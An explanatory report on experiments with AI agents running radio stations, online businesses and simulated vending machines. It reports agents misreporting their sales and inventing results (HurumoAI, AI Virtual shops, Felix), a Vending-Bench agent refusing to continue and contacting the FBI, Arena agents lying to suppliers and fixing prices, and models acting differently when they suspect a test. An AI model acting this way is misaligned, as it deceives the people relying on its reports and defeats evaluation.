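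Andon Labs attributed these results partly to an overly simple harness, which it replaced with the one it uses for the boutique and the café. The stations opened to the public on May 14 and drew thousands of listeners, some of whom tried to manipulate the presenters. Shimabukuro gives the following results from Andon Labs' July 7 update. The last column shows revenue per hour of listening by one person.

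| Station | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| All four | 27,600 | $5,701 | $0.21 |

These numbers were published in an article written with an AI model, but they are at least consistent with each other. The dollar amounts add up to the article's total of $5,700, and Claude's hours are 41% of the listening time, as the article reports.

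Surprisingly, every Andon FM station took in more per hour of listening than the BBC spends per listener-hour on programmes for Radio 2 or Radio 3. Cridland's *Data from Europe and the US* cites BBC figures of 1p for Radio 2 and 5p for Radio 3, or about 1.3 and 6.6 cents. The BBC can spend so little per listener because it has so many listeners. Radio 2's programmes cost £49 million a year in total.

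Andon FM's audience is too small. Claude's station has had 11,200 listening hours since the launch, an average of about ten listeners at a time, and it earned between $2 and $3 per hour on the air. To pay one person $25 an hour around the clock, at the same 24 cents per listening hour, it would need an average of about 105 listeners. A larger audience would probably give less per listening hour, because many of the first listeners were curious about the experiment, and people who want background music have little reason to send money to an AI.

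None of this revenue is profit. The stations had to pay for music, and somebody had to pay for running the model all day, whether or not anyone was listening. If Grok 4.3 had kept up the pace of its 5,404-message week, its $505 would have covered just over one cent per message, with nothing left for songs. That is a tight budget, and it doesn't include the hours Andon Labs' engineers worked.

The agents made poor use of the better tools. They could now write software, buy advertisements and e-mail potential sponsors, but according to Shimabukuro they mostly kept buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners. Buying music made sense at first, when a station had only a few songs to play. Spending nearly everything on the library was harder to justify after the launch, when doubling the audience might have doubled the station's income.

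### Why the results don't rank the models

In July, Claude led in both listening and revenue and GPT was third in both, but the table is not enough to call Claude the winner. Two months earlier, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that Gemini and ChatGPT had done best so far. Watson also warns that the experiment alone supports no general conclusions about what the models can do.

Each model ran only one station, so nobody can tell how much of the outcome was chance. Claude's station might have developed differently if Claude had searched the news on a different day in January. The revenue gaps are also small enough that one sponsor could change the order. Another $100 would have put Grok ahead of Claude in revenue per listening hour.

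The company names also hide changes of model. Bug and Gizmodo list the models that were running in May, including Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, but then describe months of behaviour that came from earlier models. Haiku 4.5 campaigned and tried to quit, while Opus 4.7 was running the station when Andon Labs reported its record revenue. Attributing both to "Claude" combines one model's behaviour with another's earnings. The first five months also differ from the rest because of the new harness.

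Publicity probably affected the audience figures too. Press stories in May were about an AI presenter that had tried to quit and another that had cheerfully described disasters. A presenter that never did anything strange gave people less reason to tune in. Claude's lead may therefore be partly due to publicity about the worst behaviour of the model it replaced. Another possible reason, which Shimabukuro reports, is that Claude often acknowledged individual listeners, while GPT engaged with them less.

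Andon FM's public account balances are even less useful for comparison, because an agent that spends its income on songs will have an empty account however much it earns. One Saturday in May, Bug found that Claude's station had 17 listeners and $1.80 in its account, while GPT's had two listeners and $53.

As with the shops, nearly all of this evidence comes from Andon Labs. Its main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work on their own, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, so it has no obvious reason to favour a particular model. But outsiders can listen to the streams themselves, and they have reached different verdicts. Barrett Media (2026), which covers the radio industry, stressed that the models could not reliably earn money, find sponsors or keep their programming consistent. Hill, in *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril*, also writing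 for people in radio, found the result impressive for presenters with little training. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the agents carried out the individual tasks of a radio station, which few people would have expected of software a few years earlier, but could not tell when the station had become dull.

### A station with an editor

Radio Tel Aviv in Israel uses AI in a more limited way. Its presenter, Odelia AI, hosts a two-hour weekday programme in a prime slot. The project's team calls her the country's first autonomous radio host, although a person reviews and edits every script that Gemini drafts. A voice generator from ElevenLabs reads the scripts out, and another model refines the audio before it airs. The team says Odelia went six months without missing a show.

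Gemini models also wrote Backlink Broadcast's catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest," so an editor seems to make a large difference. Anyone reading the scripts would have deleted the phrase within a day or two. Deleting it also keeps it out of the approved scripts, so if the model works from those, it has fewer examples to copy. But Odelia's job is also easier because she fills about ten hours a week instead of 168 and doesn't have to manage a budget or find sponsors. Radio Tel Aviv reports interest from listeners and sponsors but has not published audience figures that would allow a comparison with Andon FM.

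Supervision of this kind costs more than Andon FM earns. If Claude's station had spent all its revenue on an editor at $25 an hour, it could have paid for five or six minutes of work per hour of broadcasting. That is too little to check every script but plenty to listen to a sample each day. Sampling would have caught the catchphrase, the weather report and the fictitious sponsors early. It would not reliably catch a single offensive broadcast, such as the one about the cyclone, before listeners heard it.

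Commercial stations have mostly kept people in charge. Shimabukuro mentions AI presenters at Absolut Radio AI in Germany, Loop in Finland and Radio Lozärn in Switzerland, all of which use products from Radio.Cloud. These products write and voice news, weather and other short items for a station's own team. A broadcaster with a reputation and existing advertisers saves by recording fewer routine announcements. Giving an AI agent control of the budget as well would add a lot of risk and save little more.

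### Automated news

News needs more checking than music presentation, because a fluent, varied script can still be wrong. HIPTHER.FM, an internet station for people in gaming, financial technology and related industries, began broadcasting on July 28, 2026. On weekdays its system collects headlines from news feeds, turns them into scripts and produces an hourly bulletin with synthetic voices from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Two artificial hosts, Marcus and Nova, link the items, and AI composed the music.

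This system is closer to an assembly line than to an agent. It repeats the same steps every hour and does not decide how to spend money or whether to change the format. It is also less likely to get stuck the way Gemini did, because every bulletin starts from new headlines. A publisher that already has written articles can produce each additional bulletin cheaply, so even a small professional audience might be worth serving, though HIPTHER.FM's launch provides little evidence of whether that audience exists.

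The weakness of such a system is that a headline contains very little information. The writing can also go wrong. PulseAugur, a website that collects AI news, published a summary of the Andon FM experiment titled *We let AIs run radio stations*. According to its label, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, wrote it from four sources. The summary wrongly presents the experiment as the launch of a tool for automating radio stations. Andon Labs was running the stations itself, as the first paragraph of its post makes clear.

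At least two of the four sources were a link on the forum Hacker News and a social media post, both containing little more than the headline. The model apparently filled in the rest with details typical of a technology announcement. Readers can see from the label that a model wrote the summary, but not that the model may never have read the article. Someone who followed the link could have corrected the mistake in a minute. But for a site that summarises hundreds of stories a day, checking each one would take several hours of paid work, which sites automate in large part to avoid.

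Errors like this are harder to notice than a broken radio station. Anyone who listened to Backlink Broadcast for ten minutes would have heard the catchphrase, but PulseAugur's summary reads like ordinary technology news, so only a reader who already knows the story would see that it is wrong.

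## What happens when individuals hand an online business to an agent?

Most of the agents that individuals have put in charge of an online business and written about have earned little or nothing. One agent, Felix, has reportedly brought in more than $170,000, mostly by selling guides and add-ons for AI agents. The operators report nearly all these figures themselves. The best-checked case is a contest between four agent-run T-shirt shops, where a person read the sales from the shops' accounts. Three of the four agents had been wrong about their own orders.

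### Publishing without readers

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computer or a rented server. In *I Let an AI Agent Run My Developer Content Business*, the developer Webby Wisp describes handing a small publishing business to an OpenClaw agent for a week in March 2026.

The agent's goal was to earn money from articles and tools for people who build with AI. It could publish on Dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, release code packages, manage products in the online shop Gumroad and search the web. Webby Wisp set no deadline and approved nothing in advance. By the end of the week, the agent had published 22 articles and earned $0. The articles drew 457 views, or about 21 each.

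The agent kept the business running. It repaired scheduled jobs that had failed 16 times in a row. It also found that its most-read article linked to a free tool, and changed the link to a product for sale. But it published 11 articles in one day, half the week's total.

Webby Wisp blames distribution. Reddit and Hacker News, where many programmers find new tools, expect accounts to have a history, so a person would have had to post there. The developer kept putting off this task, which would have taken about 30 minutes. Webby Wisp thinks the posts could have multiplied the views by ten. Even with that many views, the business would have made only about $170 if one reader in 500 had bought its $19 kit.

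Other OpenClaw agents had the same trouble. *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days* (feralghost, 2026) describes an agent that was told to build an audience. It made 104 YouTube videos and gained four subscribers. At $115 a month, the agent cost more than $50 per subscriber. The agent in Adam cipher's *20 Days Running an AI Agent Unsupervised* released seven products and sent 39 cold e-mails, but its net revenue was $0.

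Tally, the agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000, would have to sell 257 copies of its $39 handbook. On the evening of its second day, at the end of September 2026, it had sold none. It had counted 24 visitors and had two followers on Bluesky. At 24 visitors a day, nearly one in five would have to buy. Running Unattended forbids spam, fake reviews and posing as a human, which rules out some quick ways to get attention. The agent found a competitor that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still reported $0. Tally's final result won't be known until its 60 days end in late November 2026.

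Adding more agents doesn't bring in customers either. RhinoMoney's *60 AI agents are running a real business right now* (2026) describes a company of more than 60 agents with executives, managers and three boards, one of which met every hour to discuss the lack of revenue. After six weeks, revenue was still $0. The agents ran about 500 times a day for a total of $5 to $15 a month, or at most a tenth of a cent per run. Figures in Zac's *How much did it cost to run me for 72 hours?* (2026) imply that another agent cost at least 15 cents per session. Most of RhinoMoney's runs must therefore have been very short, and its 60 agents did much less work than a reader might assume.

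### Four T-shirt shops

In AI Village, a project by the organisation Sage, several agents, each with its own computer, work towards a goal while the public watches. In the summer of 2025, four agents had about three weeks to open merchandise stores, and the one with the highest profit would win. They used Printful, a company that prints a shirt only after a customer orders it, so they needed no stock. They had no money for advertising. People solved some of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and spectators could advise the agents in a chat until the team closed it to the public.

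At the end, Adam, a member of the team, looked up the results in the Printful accounts and announced them in AI Digest's *Holiday*. The second column below shows what the agents believed.

| Agent | Orders it believed it had | Actual orders | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
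| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4 | $106 | $22 |

The four shops together made a profit of $255 on sales of $979, not counting model usage or the team's time. Strangers did buy the shirts, but the profit was far too small to cover either cost.

Opus overstated its sales because it had misread the Printful interface, while o3 and Gemini understated theirs, apparently because they had not checked their order pages for some time. Agents can therefore make false reports without a motive to exaggerate. The false reports also spread to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still states that o3 had no sales and that Gemini never listed a product.

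The agents knew just as little about what they were selling. After the contest, spectators pointed out that most of the shirts came in only one size, and one buyer had ordered an extra-small that they couldn't wear. The agents hadn't realised that Printful required them to click each size separately. A day later, Opus found that the shirt it thought it had fixed was available only in 5XL.

### Research and made-up results

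An agent that runs a business has to find out what people want, who might buy it and whether its own work is succeeding. Mistakes here are serious because every later decision depends on what the agent finds.

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents as its co-founders and employees, to build and run an app. He used Lindy.AI, a service that gives each agent a persona, an e-mail address, a phone number and a Slack account. The company's app, Sloth Surf, sends an agent to browse the web for people who are tempted to procrastinate, then e-mails them a summary. After nearly a year, the app had some users, but the company had no revenue or investors.

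Ratliff estimated in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what the agents reported was completely made up. He also had to check the other 90%, because true reports looked the same as false ones. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Ash, the agent serving as chief technology officer, claimed a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place, and that Kyle, the co-CEO, invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment.

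The agents' memory made this worse, because once an invented fact was in an agent's notes, the agent treated it as true in later conversations. The agents also rarely continued a task unless Ratliff prompted them, but when he joked about a company retreat, they sent more than 150 messages in two hours. They used up $30 in model credits before he shut them down.

Agents in AI Village accepted spectators' claims in the chat as market data, even though they had web browsers. Spectators told them that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that goldfish had risen 9,872% and that a presidential decree subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its design of a neural network blooming like a flower and drew a Japanese bear instead.

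The agents had mixed results finding customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to influencers at "influencer.jp", which was not a real domain, and found out when the e-mails bounced. It also found that its Google advertising campaign had never started. Ratliff's agents did better with a narrower task. They were very good at gathering investors' e-mail addresses but poor at work that required judgement, according to a summary of kill switch's *why are AI agents everywhere?* (2026), a podcast about his experiment. Addresses are easy to test by sending a message, unlike claims about demand, which can take weeks to disprove.

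Agents can easily automate topic research, but it is often unclear how much that research is worth. Webby Wisp's agent searched for trends in AI tools every four hours and posted what it found. This gave the developer a daily briefing, but few people read the articles. RhinoMoney sells research directly. For $99, its AI executives write a report that analyses another company and suggests where agents could replace routine work. The free version promises three opportunities with estimated returns. Buyers cannot easily check those estimates, and the same AI executives had earned RhinoMoney nothing in six weeks.

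People usually caught the agents' false claims, but other agents can catch them too. Opus advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5% in its T-shirt shop. Another agent, o3, went through the checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, AI Digest's editors corrected Gemini's story of a shop ruined by software bugs. Most of the bugs were Gemini's own misclicks, and its shop had opened 13 days before the end. In both cases, someone checked the agent's claim against evidence it had not written. An agent that read only Opus's advertisements would have had no reason to doubt the discount.

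### Felix and its guides

Felix sells much the same kind of product as Tally and Webby Wisp's agent, but its operator, the writer Nat Eliason, already had an audience. His articles on X about his OpenClaw agent had drawn hundreds of thousands of views before he turned it into a business, according to Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026). *Full Tutorial* (Yang, 2026) reports that he gave Felix $1,000, an X account and access to the payment service Stripe. Felix's goal was to make a million dollars.

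On the first night, Eliason told Felix to create a product it could make entirely by itself. By morning it had built a website and written a PDF guide to putting an AI agent to work, now priced at $29. Eliason supplied the missing Stripe keys and gave his approval, and the guide made more than $1,000 on its first day. In Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417*, he says he has never read the guide. When some buyers complained that it was shallow, he forwarded their complaints to Felix, which expanded it from 29 pages to 66.

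Felix then opened Claw Mart, a marketplace where people sell skills and ready-made set-ups for OpenClaw agents. It also offered to set up agents for businesses for $2,000 each, plus $500 a month for maintenance. The set-up service brought in about $12,000 before Eliason paused it because Felix kept forgetting what clients had asked for. Felix told one client three times that a problem was fixed when it wasn't. Eliason responded with a mandatory checklist that ends with a full test. This helps explain why the guide was the better business, since selling a PDF doesn't require remembering earlier conversations with the customer.

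Eliason still makes many of the decisions. Felix proposes a plan each night, and Eliason approves or changes it in the morning. In a text interview with the newsletter The Next New Thing, Felix compared itself to "a junior employee with a blocker list". Another agent, Iris, answers 80 to 90% of support e-mails without help and passes the rest to Felix, which refers the problems it can't solve to Eliason.

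Revenue was $177,417 after about two months, according to the same interview. The guide and ready-made agent personas brought in $76,444, and Felix's own products on Claw Mart brought in another $80,991. The marketplace's share of sales was $19,512, and a separate product made $470. Almost 90% of the money came from Felix selling its own guides and set-ups, and very little came from customers who wanted something unrelated to AI agents.

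### Polsia's revenue and its customers' revenue

Polsia offers agent-run businesses as a service. The customer supplies an idea, and Polsia's agents build the product, fix bugs, answer support requests and run advertisements. Polsia's founder told Fortune (2026) that the agents work every night and then e-mail the customer a report. Fortune calls him Broca, while other accounts call him Ben Cera. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* gives the price as $50 a month plus 20% of the customer's revenue.

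Cera reported that Polsia's run rate, which is recent revenue extended over a whole year, was nearly $800,000 less than two months after the launch and $4.5 million in March 2026. It was approaching $10 million when Polsia raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, according to Chowdhry's *Polsia*. But Cera acknowledges in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that about half of customers leave in their first month. He also counts one-off purchases, such as domain names, in the run rate. Polsia will collect $10 million in a year only if new customers keep replacing those who leave.

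These sums are what people pay Polsia, and they can grow even if those people's own businesses sell nothing. henrythe9th's *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI* reports more than 5,900 companies and over $6 million in annual revenue for Polsia, which allows a rough estimate of the companies' sales. If each company paid $50 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $3.5 million a year. Even if the remaining $2.5 million all came from Polsia's 20% share of sales, the average company would sell about $175 a month, before paying for advertising.

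The average could be higher if many companies paid no subscription, or lower because some of the money came from one-off purchases. Polsia could settle this by publishing how much it collects from the 20% share. Cera let his agent answer henrythe9th's questions, but the agent declined to help work out the company's revenue.

### Why reported revenue is a poor guide

Nobody knows how many people have handed an online business to an agent. An operator whose agent earns nothing can switch it off without telling anyone, so published cases probably make success look more common than it is. Published accounts of failure often promote a product. Webby Wisp's account of a week with $0 in revenue ends with an offer of a $19 kit, and RhinoMoney's leads to its $99 report.

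When a business sells guides to running agents, its own success story also becomes part of its advertising. A large revenue figure attracts buyers who hope to copy it, and their purchases increase the figure. Others can sell the story too. Agent Arena's *The €200K AI Agent Blueprint* explains how Felix works and costs $29, the same as Felix's own guide.

The money may also depend on people watching the experiment. Felix had some of its best sales days after Eliason appeared on Yang's podcast, and Andrew Warner, who interviewed him for Mixergy, had bought the guide himself. For comparison, *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that AI Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity one year and only $510 the next, although the agents had become much more capable. Tekofsky, who wrote it, attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following along.

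Figures can also grow as people repeat them. Warner remembered the set-up service making about $30,000 in a day, but Eliason told him it had made about $12,000 in total. Felix also reported the wrong daily revenue three nights in a row, because it compiled the figures at 3 a.m. and counted only the first three hours of the new day.

### Checking the $300,000 claim

The most widely shared claim about Felix is that it made $300,000 in a month. OpenClaw Report, an unsigned website, calls this strictly true and traces it to a post on X. The newsletter Ultrathink breaks down a similar total after the first month:

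| Source | Amount | What it probably is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | $60,000 | Purchases by customers |
| Ether, a cryptocurrency | $85,000 | Mostly fees from trading in a Felix token |
| Felix tokens | $150,000 | Market value of unsold tokens |
| Total | $295,000 | |

Customers' purchases make up about a fifth of the total. Fans of the project created the token, and Eliason told Bankless that he would leave Felix's holdings untouched. The paper value of those holdings is not revenue, and selling them all at once would push the price down. The trading fees are real income, but they come from speculation on a token and are weak evidence of whether an agent can run a shop.

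One way to check the $60,000 is Felix's profile on TrustMRR, a website that calculates a company's revenue by connecting to its payment account through a read-only key. This is better evidence than a screenshot, though TrustMRR's *FAQ* warns that its figures can differ from the payment provider's by up to 30%, or $18,000 here. TrustMRR works with Stripe and similar companies, so it can't confirm the ether or the tokens, although OpenClaw Report cites it in support of the whole claim.

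The "verified" label also covers less of a profile than a visitor might think. In October 2026, TrustMRR's *Felix Craft* listed lifetime revenue of $209,265 in a descriptive text field, which an AI model can write from public information and the owner can edit. Nothing shows how old the figure is, so readers can't tell from it whether sales have slowed since the spring.

A full check would need the records of all three Stripe accounts Felix uses. An accountant would subtract refunds and the money Claw Mart owes to other sellers, then make sure no sale is counted twice. TrustMRR collects no customer names, so the accountant would also have to look at who the buyers were and how they found the site, which could be done in private.

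Costs are less of a concern. OpenClaw Report estimates them at $1,500 a month. Even after also subtracting pay for Eliason's time, at 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, $60,000 in sales would have left about $41,000 before fees and refunds. If the Stripe figure is right, Felix almost certainly made a profit that month.

It is much less certain that the agent was the reason. To find out, someone without a following would have to run the same agent with the same products and no press coverage. The closest case is Webby Wisp's agent, which used the same harness, offered a similar product at a lower price, and earned nothing. But it ran for only a week, and its kit may have been worse than Felix's guide.

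## How well do agents do in controlled tests of running a business?

In the best-known simulation, the strongest AI model turns $500 into about $16,500 over a simulated year of running a vending machine, roughly a quarter of what the test's designers think a good strategy would earn. Unlike the boutique, the café and the radio stations, a simulation lets several models start from the same position and repeat the trial, which helps to separate skill from luck. But when the same designers let models start businesses with real money, every business they listed was losing money.

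### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test for comparing AI models, that the founders of Andon Labs built before they had any real vending machines. In the simulation, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by e-mail and sets prices. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

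The wholesalers are real companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o writes their replies, using facts about them from the web. A formula simulates the customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to the price. If a drink normally sells ten a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, would reduce sales by 15%, to 8.5 a day. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the choice of products, and adds some random variation.

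The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs, all from the same starting point. A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. One person who knew nothing about the test also played it for five hours through a chat window.

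| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the human player, but it sold nothing in one of its runs. The human player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from their single run.

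The scoring also overstated how well the best run did. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using the stock it already had in storage. The score counted this stockpile at its full wholesale value, although a real owner might never have sold it.

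### How a late delivery ended a business

Most of the failed runs that Backlund and Petersson examined began with the agent trying to fill the machine before its order had arrived. The agent received an e-mail with the expected delivery date and tried to fill the machine that morning. The goods sometimes came later in the day, and a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent decided that the system had broken down. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a "cyber financial crime". By then it had lost $24 and still had $476, but it refused every later prompt to continue.

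Other models failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. The goods had arrived, but after the agent's only stock check. o3-mini started writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and later wrote messages begging for something to do, even searching for cat videos. It then started writing a story with itself as a character. The character noticed the date on an old delivery email, and the agent worked out that the goods had arrived after its first attempt to stock them. It filled the machine and made some sales.

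As may have happened on Andon FM, the agents probably made these breakdowns worse by imitating their own earlier messages.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Most models stopped selling partway through the long runs, but Backlund and Petersson argue that full context windows were not the cause. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens (pieces of words), and the researchers showed each one only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. They also compared the day when this memory filled up with the day when sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory did. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

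This is good evidence that long prompts did not confuse the models, but weaker evidence that the models did not forget their orders. Once the memory is full, the oldest messages drop out of the prompt, so an agent that forgot its orders should fail some time later. Seven of the nine models did stop selling after their memory filled.

Two other findings make it less likely that forgetting is the main cause. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory, and agents sometimes misread delivery dates, which is not a memory failure. However, the memory experiment covers only one small model with five runs per setting, and the agents could save notes outside the prompt. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them.

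Removing the daily fee didn't help either. GPT-4o mini sold no more without it, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that the company released in 2025, after running real machines in offices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

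Every run now covers a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is only the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count. The agent learns this from its instructions at the start.

The newest scores come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 15, 2026), a Chinese article that reports Andon Labs' results. Most of the others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026). The last column compares each score with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate for a good strategy. The table shows only some of the models Andon Labs has tested.

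| Model | Reported | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | 15% |

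Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, so the top score doubled in about nine months. By September, the record had been rising by an average of $822 a month. At that rate it would not reach $63,000 until 2031, though a model with a much better strategy could get there sooner.

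The best models' performance no longer deteriorates halfway through. According to Andon Labs, they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. Weaker models lose much of their profit when buying stock. GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink, and once paid a supplier that had already gone out of business. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods.

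Each score is an average of only five or six runs, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 scored $245 more than the older Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7.

The $63,000 is a calculation that assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats it as the level of a skilled human on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. However, the people who calculated it knew how the simulation worked. Someone playing for the first time might earn far less, as the person in the first Vending-Bench did. The gap between the models' results and the $63,000 shows that they miss a lot of available profit, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with a typical shopkeeper.

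The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. At the prices an outside customer would pay, a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. An owner with one machine could reasonably choose either. The choice would matter more in the real boutique, where the model cost more to run than the shop took in.

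### Models that recognise the test

Fable 5.2 identified the test as a simulation. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged and customers' complaints as test questions, and questioned whether the companies it traded with were real.

Much of this suspicion was correct. The published rules do mention dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands, and the agent's instructions say that someone will evaluate its performance after a year. Excessive caution hurt the agent's results, although Andon Labs thinks this explains only part of the low score. Fable 5.2 still earned much more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which finished with $5,422.

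A test score is a poor guide to real behaviour if the model acts differently when it expects a test. Some early evidence of this comes from outside business simulations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing made almost no difference, lowering its rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

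Anthropic, the model's developer, has not settled the question either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on the related model Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test conversations, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed. In a business test, an agent that expects traps may order too cautiously and earn less than it would in a real shop, or it may treat suppliers more honestly.

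### Machines that compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can e-mail one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. The agents know their rivals are AI models but not which ones, because every agent uses a human name.

For its September post, Andon Labs ran four games between three new models:

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Change |
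| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three agents earned less when competing with each other than when running alone, as expected, since they shared customers and undercut each other's prices. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The other two agents swapped ranks, but they finished less than $200 apart, so the swap may be due to chance.

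Similarly, in July, Opus 5 finished the Arena with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400, although it had earned more than Sol when each ran alone, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with about $3,200. Running a machine well and beating a rival are therefore somewhat different skills. Some agents also lied to suppliers or agreed to fix prices, so a high balance doesn't prove good management.

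### Agents that trade people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell real goods for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they had in mind. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack, where the agents posted items, haggled with each other and closed deals without asking their owners for approval.

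Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but only the research team knew which until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

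The stronger model got better terms. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less. These differences are noticeable because half of all items sold for $12 or less. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Part of Opus's advantage may come from finding more eager buyers, because the agents chose their own trading partners.

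Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices to begin with. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. They didn't pay less as buyers either.

People represented by the weaker model hardly seemed to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

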